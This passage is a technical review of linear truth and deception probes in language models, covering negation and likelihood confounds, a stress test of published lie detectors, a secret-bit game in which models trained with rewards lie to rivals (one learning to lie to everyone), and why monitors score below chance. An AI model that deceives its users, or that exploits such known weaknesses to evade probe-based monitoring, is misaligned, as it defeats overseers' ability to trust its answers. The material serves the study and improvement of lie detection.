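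Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that made no factual claims, labeled only by whether the final token was likely. These probes were accurate on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some of the datasets where likelihood and truth were opposed. In the larger models, probes trained on true and false statements often did well on those datasets, so they were detecting more than likelihood.

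### How a truth direction turns round

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. Let *τ* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their model of an activation is

*a* = *μ* + *τ t*<sub>G</sub> + *τp t*<sub>P</sub>

where *μ* is the average for that topic and sentence type, *t*<sub>G</sub> is a general truth direction and *t*<sub>P</sub> is a direction whose meaning depends on polarity. The product *τp* is +1 for "Paris is in France" and also for the false "Paris is not in France". It is −1 whenever the sentence pairs Paris with Japan. For sentences of this kind, *t*<sub>P</sub> therefore records whether the two things named belong together, regardless of what the sentence claims about them.

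Affirmative statements separate along *t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>, and negated ones along *t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly the first direction. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is proportional to the product of the two:

(*t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>) · (*t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>) = |*t*<sub>G</sub>|² − |*t*<sub>P</sub>|²

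The ranking reverses if *t*<sub>P</sub> is longer than *t*<sub>G</sub>, carries no information if they are equally long, and holds if *t*<sub>G</sub> is longer. Marks and Tegmark had seen all three cases in LLaMA-2-13B. The direction separating true from false city sentences was opposite to the one for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it in middle layers, and aligned with it in later layers. So whether a probe "fails on negation" can depend on which layer the researcher chooses.

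The remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated statements. The two separating directions then average to *t*<sub>G</sub>, because *t*<sub>P</sub> cancels. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, the paper's probe, built this way, detected lies with 95% accuracy in 52 scenarios that were more realistic, against 79% for ordinary logistic regression. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same method on Qwen3-32B and reports an AUROC of 1.0 for affirmative and negated statements separately.

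*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on only affirmative statements in Llama models of increasing capability, and found that the direction they learned was more consistent under negation in the more capable models. The paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, which is a low bar for a lie detector.

Properties other than negation could also be confounded with truth. A commenter on Bürger's summary asked whether *t*<sub>G</sub> might itself be a combination that would reverse on, say, French text. Bürger replied that ruling this out would require testing every possible change of distribution. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models contain truth directions ranging from domain-specific to fully general. On that view, a narrow training set can yield a direction that tracks truth only within the domain it covers.

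### Why text ties truth to its source

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model would represent truth. They hypothesize that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that detects one falsehood can better predict the next sentence.

Their evidence from real text is thin. In 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled 2.1% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article both had this label 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. But an event can also get this label when an article correctly reports that it did not happen, so the figure is little evidence of how false claims cluster.

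The toy model is more informative. Each training example contains a subject and an attribute, followed by a second subject and attribute. With probability *ρ* both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which kind of example it is looking at reduces a model's prediction error on the last token by

*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

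This is a full bit when half the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

With *ρ* at 0.99, a one-layer transformer memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 batches. Even that small incentive was enough that, after about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true from false. At about the same time, the model became less confident in its memorised answer after a false pair. The attention layer averages the subject and attribute vectors. Training has made these nearly opposite for correct pairs, so they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector than false pairs do. The next step rescales every vector to a standard length, which converts this difference in length into one that a linear probe can read.

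In this toy world, the correct attribute is the one that usually accompanies the subject, so truth and frequency coincide. The model also uses its truth signal to predict what the current text will say next, so the signal partly describes the speaker. Llama-3-8B was similarly sensitive to earlier text. It gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one of several possible mechanisms. If it is even partly right, text from a sincerely mistaken speaker is a good test of a truth probe.

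### Three datasets that set truth against something else

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran that test on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as its usual assistant and once as one of 15 personas who would get the answer wrong. The personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. This produced 8,916 answers.

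They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant. A model playing a flat-earther isn't deceiving anyone in the ordinary sense, so someone who wants to detect insincerity could reasonably prefer a probe that follows the persona's beliefs. The stricter definition suits a monitor meant to catch false information, whatever its cause.

In the original data, every true answer came after assistant instructions and every false answer came after persona instructions, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the instructions. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same persona instructions and ran the probes again. In the new data, the false answer is more likely than the true one and is the one that fits the instructions.

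They also built three smaller datasets, each meant to oppose truth to one property:

- For **likelihood**, the model first sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most previous answers are wrong. The wrong answer to the next question is then more probable than the right one in every pair.
- For **persona belief**, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief about arithmetic, but the instructions leave the character free to state the right answer.
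- For **compliance**, the instructions demand a particular answer format. The wrong answer obeys the format and the right answer breaks it. The required format varies, so no single punctuation mark gives the answer away.

In the comments on *How well do truth probes generalise*, a LessWrong post about Llama-2-13b-chat, Marks had already recommended testing truth probes on negated sentences, because truth and likelihood are negatively correlated in them. Commenters also noted that negation does not separate truth from what people believe.

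### Reading a score below one half

An invented example shows how these datasets work. Let *t* be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let *c* be +1 if the answer has the confounding property and −1 if it doesn't. A probe's score is

*s* = *w*<sub>t</sub> *t* + *w*<sub>c</sub> *c* + *e*

where the leftover *e* is −1, 0 or 1 equally often. Suppose the two weights always add up to 1.

In ordinary data, where *c* equals *t*, the right answers score 0, 1 and 2 and the wrong answers score −2, −1 and 0. The right answer scores higher in eight of the nine pairings and ties in the other. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC is 8.5/9 = 0.94, however the weight is divided between *w*<sub>t</sub> and *w*<sub>c</sub>. On an anti-correlated dataset, *c* equals −*t* and the score becomes (*w*<sub>t</sub> − *w*<sub>c</sub>)*t* + *e*.

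| Weight on truth | Weight on confounder | AUROC, confounder agrees with truth | AUROC, confounder opposed | AUROC, confounder held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

This is the omitted-variable formula again, with *w*<sub>t</sub> as *β*, *w*<sub>c</sub> as *γ*, and *δ* switched from +1 to −1. The switch does not affect a probe for truth, but it reverses the sign of a confounder probe's association with truth. Probes that mix the two fall in between.

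The probe in the middle row gives truth half of its weight, even though its score of 0.50 on the anti-correlated set is what a probe that had learned nothing would get. The score also depends on how strongly truth and likelihood are opposed in the dataset. In the likelihood dataset, the wrong answer leads by 4.4 units of log-likelihood on average, whereas in the original persona data the right answer leads by 1.7. A probe with a modest weight on likelihood could fail the test and still work where the two are less strongly opposed.

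### What happened to the probes

The stress test covered eight published probes, plus a version of one adapted to chat. All are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data. Two were trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, and one on stories in which a character has a reason to lie or tell the truth. Another training set, DolusChat, is a large collection of true and false replies to the same instructions. Two minimal probes were each trained on a single question, answered yes and no.

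Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) introduced the Did-You-Lie probe in *Did you lie?* The probe reads a model's activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. They found that on models trained to lie, the probe kept more of its signal than other activation-based detectors, although the signal dropped sharply for all of them.

These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. "Own instructions" means that each answer follows the instructions that produced it.

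| Probe's training contrast | Own instructions | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
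| Characters with a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to being helpful | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to being deceptive | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Six of the nine earlier probes perform reasonably well in the first column. Under the shared persona, two of those six fall below chance. On the compliance dataset, eight of the nine probes rank most pairs in the wrong order.

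The exception's score of 0.956 on compliance is not a success, because it depends on the sign its developers chose by experiment. Reversing a probe's sign turns an AUROC of *s* into 1 − *s*, so with the opposite sign this probe would score 0.804 in the first column and 0.044 on compliance, much like the others.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on the chat-format statements plus questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and labelled both possible answers by their truth. Compliance and likelihood therefore opposed truth in part of the training data, so the perfect scores on those two datasets are unsurprising. The persona columns are a better test because no persona appeared in training. The probe averaged at least 0.900 in all three models, but on Gemma 3 it scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

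Probes trained on the same data performed very differently across models. Under the shared persona, the Zou probe fell from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3, a far larger drop than on Llama. The DolusChat probe scored 0.032 on compliance in Llama and 0.989 in Gemma 3. A developer can't assume that a probe recipe that passed on one model is safe to use on another.

### From a failed test to its cause

Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that many of the probes track compliance or likelihood. The scores fit that explanation, but an unusual context can also change a model's activations in other ways. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that adding context changes both the direction and size of the vector separating true from false statements. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that even contexts that should be irrelevant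 to a statement's truth often affect probe scores.

If the context merely added noise, the scores would drift towards 0.5. A score of 0.03 means that something systematic is ranking the answers backwards. It doesn't identify the something, since the negation case shows that a change of context can reverse a direction too. (*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the related point that a below-chance score does not show that the model has lost track of the truth.)

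Under the shared persona, the model did not write the true answer, and this alone might have made the probes fail. As a control, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant's instructions, where the false answer is the one the model did not write. Did-You-Lie scored 0.991 there, compared with 0.328 under the persona, so text the model did not write is not enough to cause the failure. But the control both removes the persona and restores the usual link between truth and compliance, so it cannot show which change helped.

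The confounder scores also poorly predict which probes will fail under a persona. On Llama, Did-You-Lie did better than DolusChat on likelihood and compliance and about equally well on persona belief, but under the shared persona it scored 0.328 and DolusChat scored 0.901. On Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie passed all three tests with scores of at least 0.990 but scored 0.171 under the shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of further, unidentified confounders. Perhaps the probe detects whether the persona would regard the answer as a lie rather than whether the answer is false.

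Retraining gives stronger evidence because it changes the probe while keeping the test the same. Adding the questions with opposed instructions to the training data raised the chat-format probe's score from 0.105 to 1.000 on compliance and from 0.885 to 0.976 under the shared persona. On Gemma 4, the persona score rose from 0.215 to 0.988. On Llama, a version restricted to the original topics did equally well, so the improvement did not depend on the extra topic that came with these questions.

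However, the larger gain on Llama under the shared persona came from an earlier change unrelated to confounders. Reading the activation at the end of the turn instead of at the statement's last token raised the score from 0.607 to 0.898. The added questions also introduced explicit instructions, which the original statements lacked. Training on the same questions with instructions to give the *right* answer would show whether the probe needed training examples that oppose truth and compliance, or only examples that contain instructions.

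Steering experiments, like probes, need test data in which truth and likelihood are anti-correlated. Otherwise, an intervention that changes likelihood could look like one that changes truth. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to LLaMA-2-13B's activations to make it label false statements as true. A direction from city sentences moved the model 77% of the way, and one from the text that made no factual claims moved it 70%. But they measured this on Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95, so the results don't show by themselves which of the two the directions changed.

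A more direct test would vary truth and the confounding property independently. For compliance, this means adding right answers that obey the format and wrong answers that break it, all under the same instructions. The researcher can then compute the AUROC separately for compliant and noncompliant answers, as in the last column of the invented example. A probe that tracks only compliance would score 0.5 in both groups, and the half-and-half mixture would score 0.78. If the context had reversed the truth direction, the scores would stay below 0.5 even with compliance held fixed.

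## A truth probe that ranks answers backwards because two labels coincide

A developer who wants to detect lying in a model usually has many examples of honest answers but few of lies, so the obvious plan is to train a truth probe on the honest examples and apply it elsewhere. If the probe then scores far below chance on a model trained to deceive, the score does not by itself show that the model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it.

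*The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu of the University of Waterloo, describes another way to get the same score. In the honest examples, the true answer is always the answer the model should give, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either. Compliance similarly confounded the lie detectors in the stress test, but the answers in that test also differed in wording and format. Jayabahu used a game small enough to label, on every trial, the main things a probe might be tracking.

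### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

The system prompt in each trial states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with a single letter, using a code given in the user's message, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters and their meanings change from trial to trial.

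These two trials differ only in the word "ally" or "rival":

| Label | Definition | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The value that the rules of the game require | 1 | 0 |
| Output letter | The letter that encodes the prescribed answer | K | L |
| Actual answer | The value the model gives, decoded from its letter | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

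The random codes prevent a probe from succeeding just by predicting the next character. If the model replied "0" or "1" directly, the prescribed answer and the output character would be the same label. With the codes, the two are almost uncorrelated.

Jayabahu produced lying models in two ways. Some were only told in the system prompt to lie to rivals. Others were trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a true answer to an ally, −1 for a false one, 1.5 for a false answer to a rival and −2 for a true one. Under this scheme, lying to everyone still earned an average of (−1 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25 per trial, and Qwen2.5-14B learned to do so. It learned to lie only to rivals after the rewards were changed to 1 for following the rules and −2 for breaking them.

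### Two probes that are the same probe

Fitting a linear probe requires only activations and their labels. On ally trials, the truth labels and the prescribed-answer labels are identical, so fitting a "truth probe" is the same calculation as fitting a "prescribed-answer probe" and gives the same weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between candidate labels *perfect aliasing*.

On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always 1 minus the bit. Exchanging the positives and negatives reverses the verdict on every pairing, so:

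AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

In an example with four rival trials, the bits are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a probe gives scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. A trial with bit 1 outscores a trial with bit 0 in one of the four pairings, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The prescribed answers are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the other three pairings count as successes and the AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75. Ties count as half under both sets of labels, so the two AUROCs on rival trials always sum to 1. Jayabahu confirmed this identity at 751 combinations of model and layer, but this only tests the code, because the identity follows from the labels.

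If a probe gives some weight to each label, the ally trials constrain only the sum of the two weights, but the ranking on rival trials depends on which weight is larger, as in the invented example of a probe that mixes truth with a confounder. The software still returns a single probe because it penalises large weights, which favours the direction that can separate the ally trials with small weights, regardless of which label the developer had in mind.

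As with the stress test's below-chance scores, a score near zero is also the wrong symptom for missing information, which would give about 0.5.

### The same activations with two training sets

The remedy is to train on examples in which the two labels disagree. In mixed-context fitting, the training set includes both ally and rival trials, all labelled with the true bit. Jayabahu compared this with ally-only fitting on the same activations, taken at the last token of the prompt, and tested both probes on about 150 held-out rival trials. These are the results at the final layer:

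| Model | Source of the lying | False answers to rivals | AUROC, ally-fitted | AUROC, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewards, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewards, corrected points | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
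| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards, original settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewards, original settings | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The main result is in the first row. This model lied to rivals on every trial, and its ally-fitted score varied little across the three runs (standard deviation 0.005). The mixed probe ranked every held-out rival trial correctly, but someone who saw only the ally-fitted score might report that reinforcement learning had erased or hidden the truth.

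At Gemma's final layer, the weight vectors of the mixed probe and the ally-fitted probe had a cosine similarity of about 0.53, so the mixed probe is not just a sign-reversed copy, which would have a similarity of −1. The mixed probe also could not have recovered the bit from the prescribed answer and the user's role alone, because the bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of answer and role can reproduce that pattern. The final layer must therefore contain some further trace of the bit.

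The inversion also depends on the layer. In Gemma, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials correctly through layer 16 of 42 and began to fail around layer 24. Late layers prepare the output, so the upcoming answer may become the easiest signal for the probe to use there.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had seen a similar pattern in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They pointed out that a probe trained on Alice's prompts might track either the correct answer or the model's output. On Bob's prompts, probes in middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the output. Probes trained on Bob's prompts with true labels scored 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the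 0.867 for Alice's. Jayabahu extends this to lying learned from rewards, in a game where the two labels are exact opposites.

### Models that gave every rival the same answer

The last two models in the table appear to lie about half the time because each always gave the same answer. Llama told rivals the truth on every trial where the true bit was 1 and on none where it was 0, so it always answered 1. Mistral always answered 0. The bit is 0 about as often as 1, so a constant answer is false about half the time.

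This probably explains why their ally-fitted probes did not invert. The rules still prescribe the opposite of the bit, so the identity holds, and the same probes score 0.185 and 0.031 for the prescribed answer. But these models never learned to work out the opposite value for rivals, so their late layers may contain no reversed bit for a probe to detect. The algebra doesn't guarantee this outcome, but comparing the two reward-trained Llama models supports it, because they began as the same base model, played the same game, and differed only in the size of their training steps and batches.

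Jayabahu had checked that models did not always choose the same letter. Models that always gave the same answer passed this check, because a random code made them use both letters equally often. Reporting the lying rate separately for each value of the bit would have revealed the constant answers.

The models that played perfectly always gave the answer the rules prescribe, so an inverted probe might be tracking either what the rules require or what the model is about to output. Only trials on which a model makes mistakes could distinguish the two.

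### Learned lies and instructed lies

A probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.000 on a Llama-3.1-8B trained with rewards to lie, but between 0.985 and 0.998 on the same base model when it was only following an instruction. The instructed model was also worse at the game, lying on only 73.5% of rival trials and answering allies correctly on 90.2%. This difference in reliability could have produced the difference in scores, so the scores don't establish the more alarming possibility that training hides a truth the probe can still detect under instruction.

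Jayabahu then compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models in which both models always told allies the truth and lied to rivals. All sixteen models scored 0.000. But the lying rate alone doesn't predict inversion. An instructed Mistral model lied to rivals on every trial and still scored 0.970. It told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it had not learned to treat the two roles differently.

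### Refitting the probe or freezing it

Researchers who compare prompts or training stages must choose whether to train a new probe for each condition or keep one probe fixed. Jayabahu tried both on an instructed Llama-3.1-8B, using a simpler game without letter codes and 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals. The model's weights never changed. The frozen probe was fitted on allies in one reference version and applied to the other 14.

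Refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while the frozen probe scored from 0.875 to 1.000. The gap was largest under the most forceful instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so a developer who validated them only on honest answers would have had no reason to prefer either.

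A slightly weaker instruction already told the model always to lie to rivals and never to reveal the value, and the probe refitted for it scored 1.000. The score fell to 0.080 when the instruction also demanded that the model apply the rule to every rival request without exception. Most of that drop comes from replacing the probe, not from the stronger instruction suppressing the truth.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of training data can matter this much. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B and scored them all on the same data. The pair of honest and dishonest instructions used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer.

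A frozen probe can also get worse when the model changes, because the direction it relies on can move. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze safety probes on two models and then updated the models. After fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices, 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC. After quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, 1.9% did. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so most of the information had moved rather than disappeared.

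*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested probes that identified which word a prompt had paired with a given name, at successive stages of reinforcement learning on code. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and that of refitted probes fell to 0.792. The final gap of 0.078 shows that the original probe had become less compatible with the model, but not how much of the decline came from a rotated direction and how much from lost information.

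A frozen score therefore measures whether a direction found in one condition still works in another, while a refitted score measures how well a new probe trained in the second condition would do. If the new training data contain only honest answers, the new probe may track a different label.

### A bit that the prompt already contains

In the main comparison, mixed-context fitting added rival trials with true labels and also doubled the training set from about 350 examples to 700. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers of examples. Sample size is still unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.006 to 1.000, because extra ally trials would have had the same ambiguity as the first 350. In practice, though, a developer who has not yet caught a model lying has no labelled lies to add.

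A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit. The mixed probe may be reading a copy of that 0 or 1 that the model carried forward to the last token. The probe was already perfect at layer 4 in Gemma, which fits this explanation.

Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model has to infer the bit. The prompt might state that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and define the bit as 1 if P holds fewer. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. At layers 8 and 16, separate probes could already detect which queue was larger and the direction of the rule, so the truth probe was not simply adding those two facts. The late rise is reasonable evidence that the model had computed the bit.

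But this model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered allies correctly on 73.3%. Its ally-fitted probe scored no lower than 0.374, and three attempts to train the behaviour with rewards failed. The contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 exists only for stated bits. Mixed probes from the stated-bit game also transferred poorly to the inferred bit, scoring as low as 0.282 on a reward-trained Gemma, although new probes reached 1.000. The mixed probes therefore had not found a general direction for truth.

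The identity relies on having only two possible answers. If a model can lie about a date in hundreds of ways, the true date does not determine the prescribed lie, so the two AUROCs need not sum to one. Lies that run over several sentences also raise problems that a one-letter answer avoids, such as which tokens to probe. A perfect mixed score shows only that a probe can recover the bit, not that the model uses it.

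### Other probes that scored below chance

Two labels that often agree can cause similar trouble. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) studied two such labels, whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct when asked. Lu collected answers to maths and film questions from four models, then tested probes on the cases where the labels conflicted. In all eight comparisons, a direction computed from correct and incorrect answers in one subject, when applied to the other, ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected.

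Lu also estimated a separate direction for each label, using all four combinations of the two. The self-judgement direction transferred between subjects in every model, but the correctness direction always scored below chance. Separating the labels in the training data is therefore not enough to produce a truth direction that works elsewhere. The conflict cases are unusually hard, however, because the model is confidently mistaken about its own answers and may have no better information, whereas in Jayabahu's game the correct value is in the prompt.

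Two labels can also be confounded when they are always opposite. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* that probes could predict a model's instructed answer even when the instruction was to answer incorrectly. If every instructed answer in that condition is the opposite of the truth, the same probe with its sign reversed predicts the truth equally well, so its accuracy cannot show which of the two the model represents.

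This does not show that earlier below-chance results had the same cause. Natarajan and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.374 for a standard deception probe on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know. Unlike ally trials, their training data paired the same factual statement with an instruction to be honest in one example and deceptive in the other, and the label recorded which instruction was present. That label carries no information about whether the statement is true, so Jayabahu's identity does not apply.

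Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and the probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. This behavior resembles that of a probe that follows the prescribed answer, but the explanation is a hypothesis drawn from individual examples. Training with instructions about lying under pressure raised the score to 0.697, although that was the best of 16 candidate probes on this dataset.

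Jayabahu also cites Taufeeque and colleagues, who found an average of 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning on code. In that study, probes trained on the same kind of task still worked, and a shift in the models' representations could explain why the others failed. Jayabahu reproduced neither experiment. Attributing either result to aliasing would require checking which labels coincided in the original training data, then retraining the probes on examples where those labels differ.

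## Reasoning probes that read the format of the question

In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, two labels coincided on the training examples because of the game's rules. Labels can also coincide because of how researchers assemble a dataset. Researchers who want examples of several kinds of reasoning usually take each kind from a different benchmark, so a probe can tell the kinds apart by detecting which benchmark an example came from.

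Reasoning is usually divided into three kinds. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from examples, and abduction picks the explanation that best accounts for the evidence. If a language model processed them differently internally, researchers could look for a separate mechanism behind each.

### One benchmark for each kind of reasoning

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model, on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks.

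| Label | Benchmark | Task | Options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | Logic questions about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abductive | αNLI | Choose the hypothesis that explains two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

Sahoo and colleagues labeled each question by the benchmark it came from. Their probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the prompt. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32.

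They then ran four controls at that layer:

| Control | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the benchmark instead of the reasoning type | 100% | 33.3% |
| Predict the type from the number of options alone | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Keep only the two benchmarks with four options | Near-perfect | 50% |
| Subtract whatever benchmark, option count and response length predict | About 33.5% | 33.3% |

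They conclude that the separation is "entirely driven by format confounds". The controls support something weaker.

The first control repeats the original calculation under another name, because "deductive" and "from LogiQA" label exactly the same questions. The second scored 33.3%, which is what a classifier with no information would get. A classifier that knew only the number of options could be right two thirds of the time by calling every two-option question abductive and every four-option question deductive, so this test probably did not work as intended. The third shows that option count isn't needed to separate deductive from inductive questions, but the two benchmarks still differ in vocabulary, style and subject, and any of these would be enough to separate them.

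The paper's argument depends on the fourth control. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to predict each activation from the three format variables. They then subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. But each benchmark supplies only one reasoning type, so subtracting what the benchmark predicts amounts to subtracting each type's average activation.

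Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 9, 10 and 11 on three deductive questions, 4, 5 and 6 on three inductive ones, and −1, 0 and 1 on three abductive ones. The group averages are 10, 5 and 0. Subtracting them leaves −1, 0 and 1 in every group, so a coordinate that had separated the types perfectly no longer separates them at all. This happens whether the coordinate had encoded the type of reasoning or the benchmark's punctuation. When every class has the same average activation, the best-fitting logistic regression has all its weights at zero and does no better than chance.

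The probe would therefore have fallen to chance even if Qwen3-14B represented reasoning type perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the regression may remove genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only option count and response length in future. So neither the 100% nor the 33.5% is evidence about whether the model represents reasoning types.

Two other experiments in the paper address the question without the probe. In one, Sahoo and colleagues matched each written answer to the closest of three descriptions of reasoning styles. The match agreed with the benchmark's label 42.5% of the time, which they take as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way across benchmarks. But with several hundred answers, chance agreement would rarely exceed about 37%, so the answers do differ somewhat by benchmark. In the other experiment, steering from one reasoning type towards another corrected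 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions. This result is inconclusive because the test used at most 15 questions and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well.

### What a random split leaves in place

Cross-validation catches a probe that has memorised individual questions, but not one that recognises which benchmark a question comes from. A random split puts questions from all three benchmarks in both the training and test sets, so the shortcut works equally well on each. More questions would not help. Sahoo and colleagues also ran a permutation test, shuffling the labels 5,000 times, and obtained *p* < 0.0002. This shows that the activations predict the labels, but it doesn't rule out the shortcut as the reason.

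Holding out a whole benchmark can reveal the problem. A probe that has learned "LogiQA means deductive" has no such rule for a deductive benchmark it has never seen. The test requires at least two benchmarks per reasoning type, because holding out the only one removes that type from the training data. *Beyond Row-Level Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about probes that identify the source of a table.

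Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much difference this makes for probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets, several of which were entirely malicious or entirely benign. On Llama-3.1-8B, cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, and the datasets' official test sets gave 0.997. When Fomin trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out, the pooled AUROC was 0.912. The share of malicious–benign pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 11. Some of that rise may not be due to confounding, since a new dataset can contain a kind of attack that was absent from the training data.

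Holding out a condition that separates the two possible explanations is more informative. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or is in real use. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and real user requests, which also differ in format. Devbunova trained one this way on Llama-3.1-8B, then added two kinds of prompt that pair the format of one with the purpose of the other.

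| Prompts | Purpose | Flagged as a test, usual training | Flagged as a test, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0% | 100% |
| User requests | Real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

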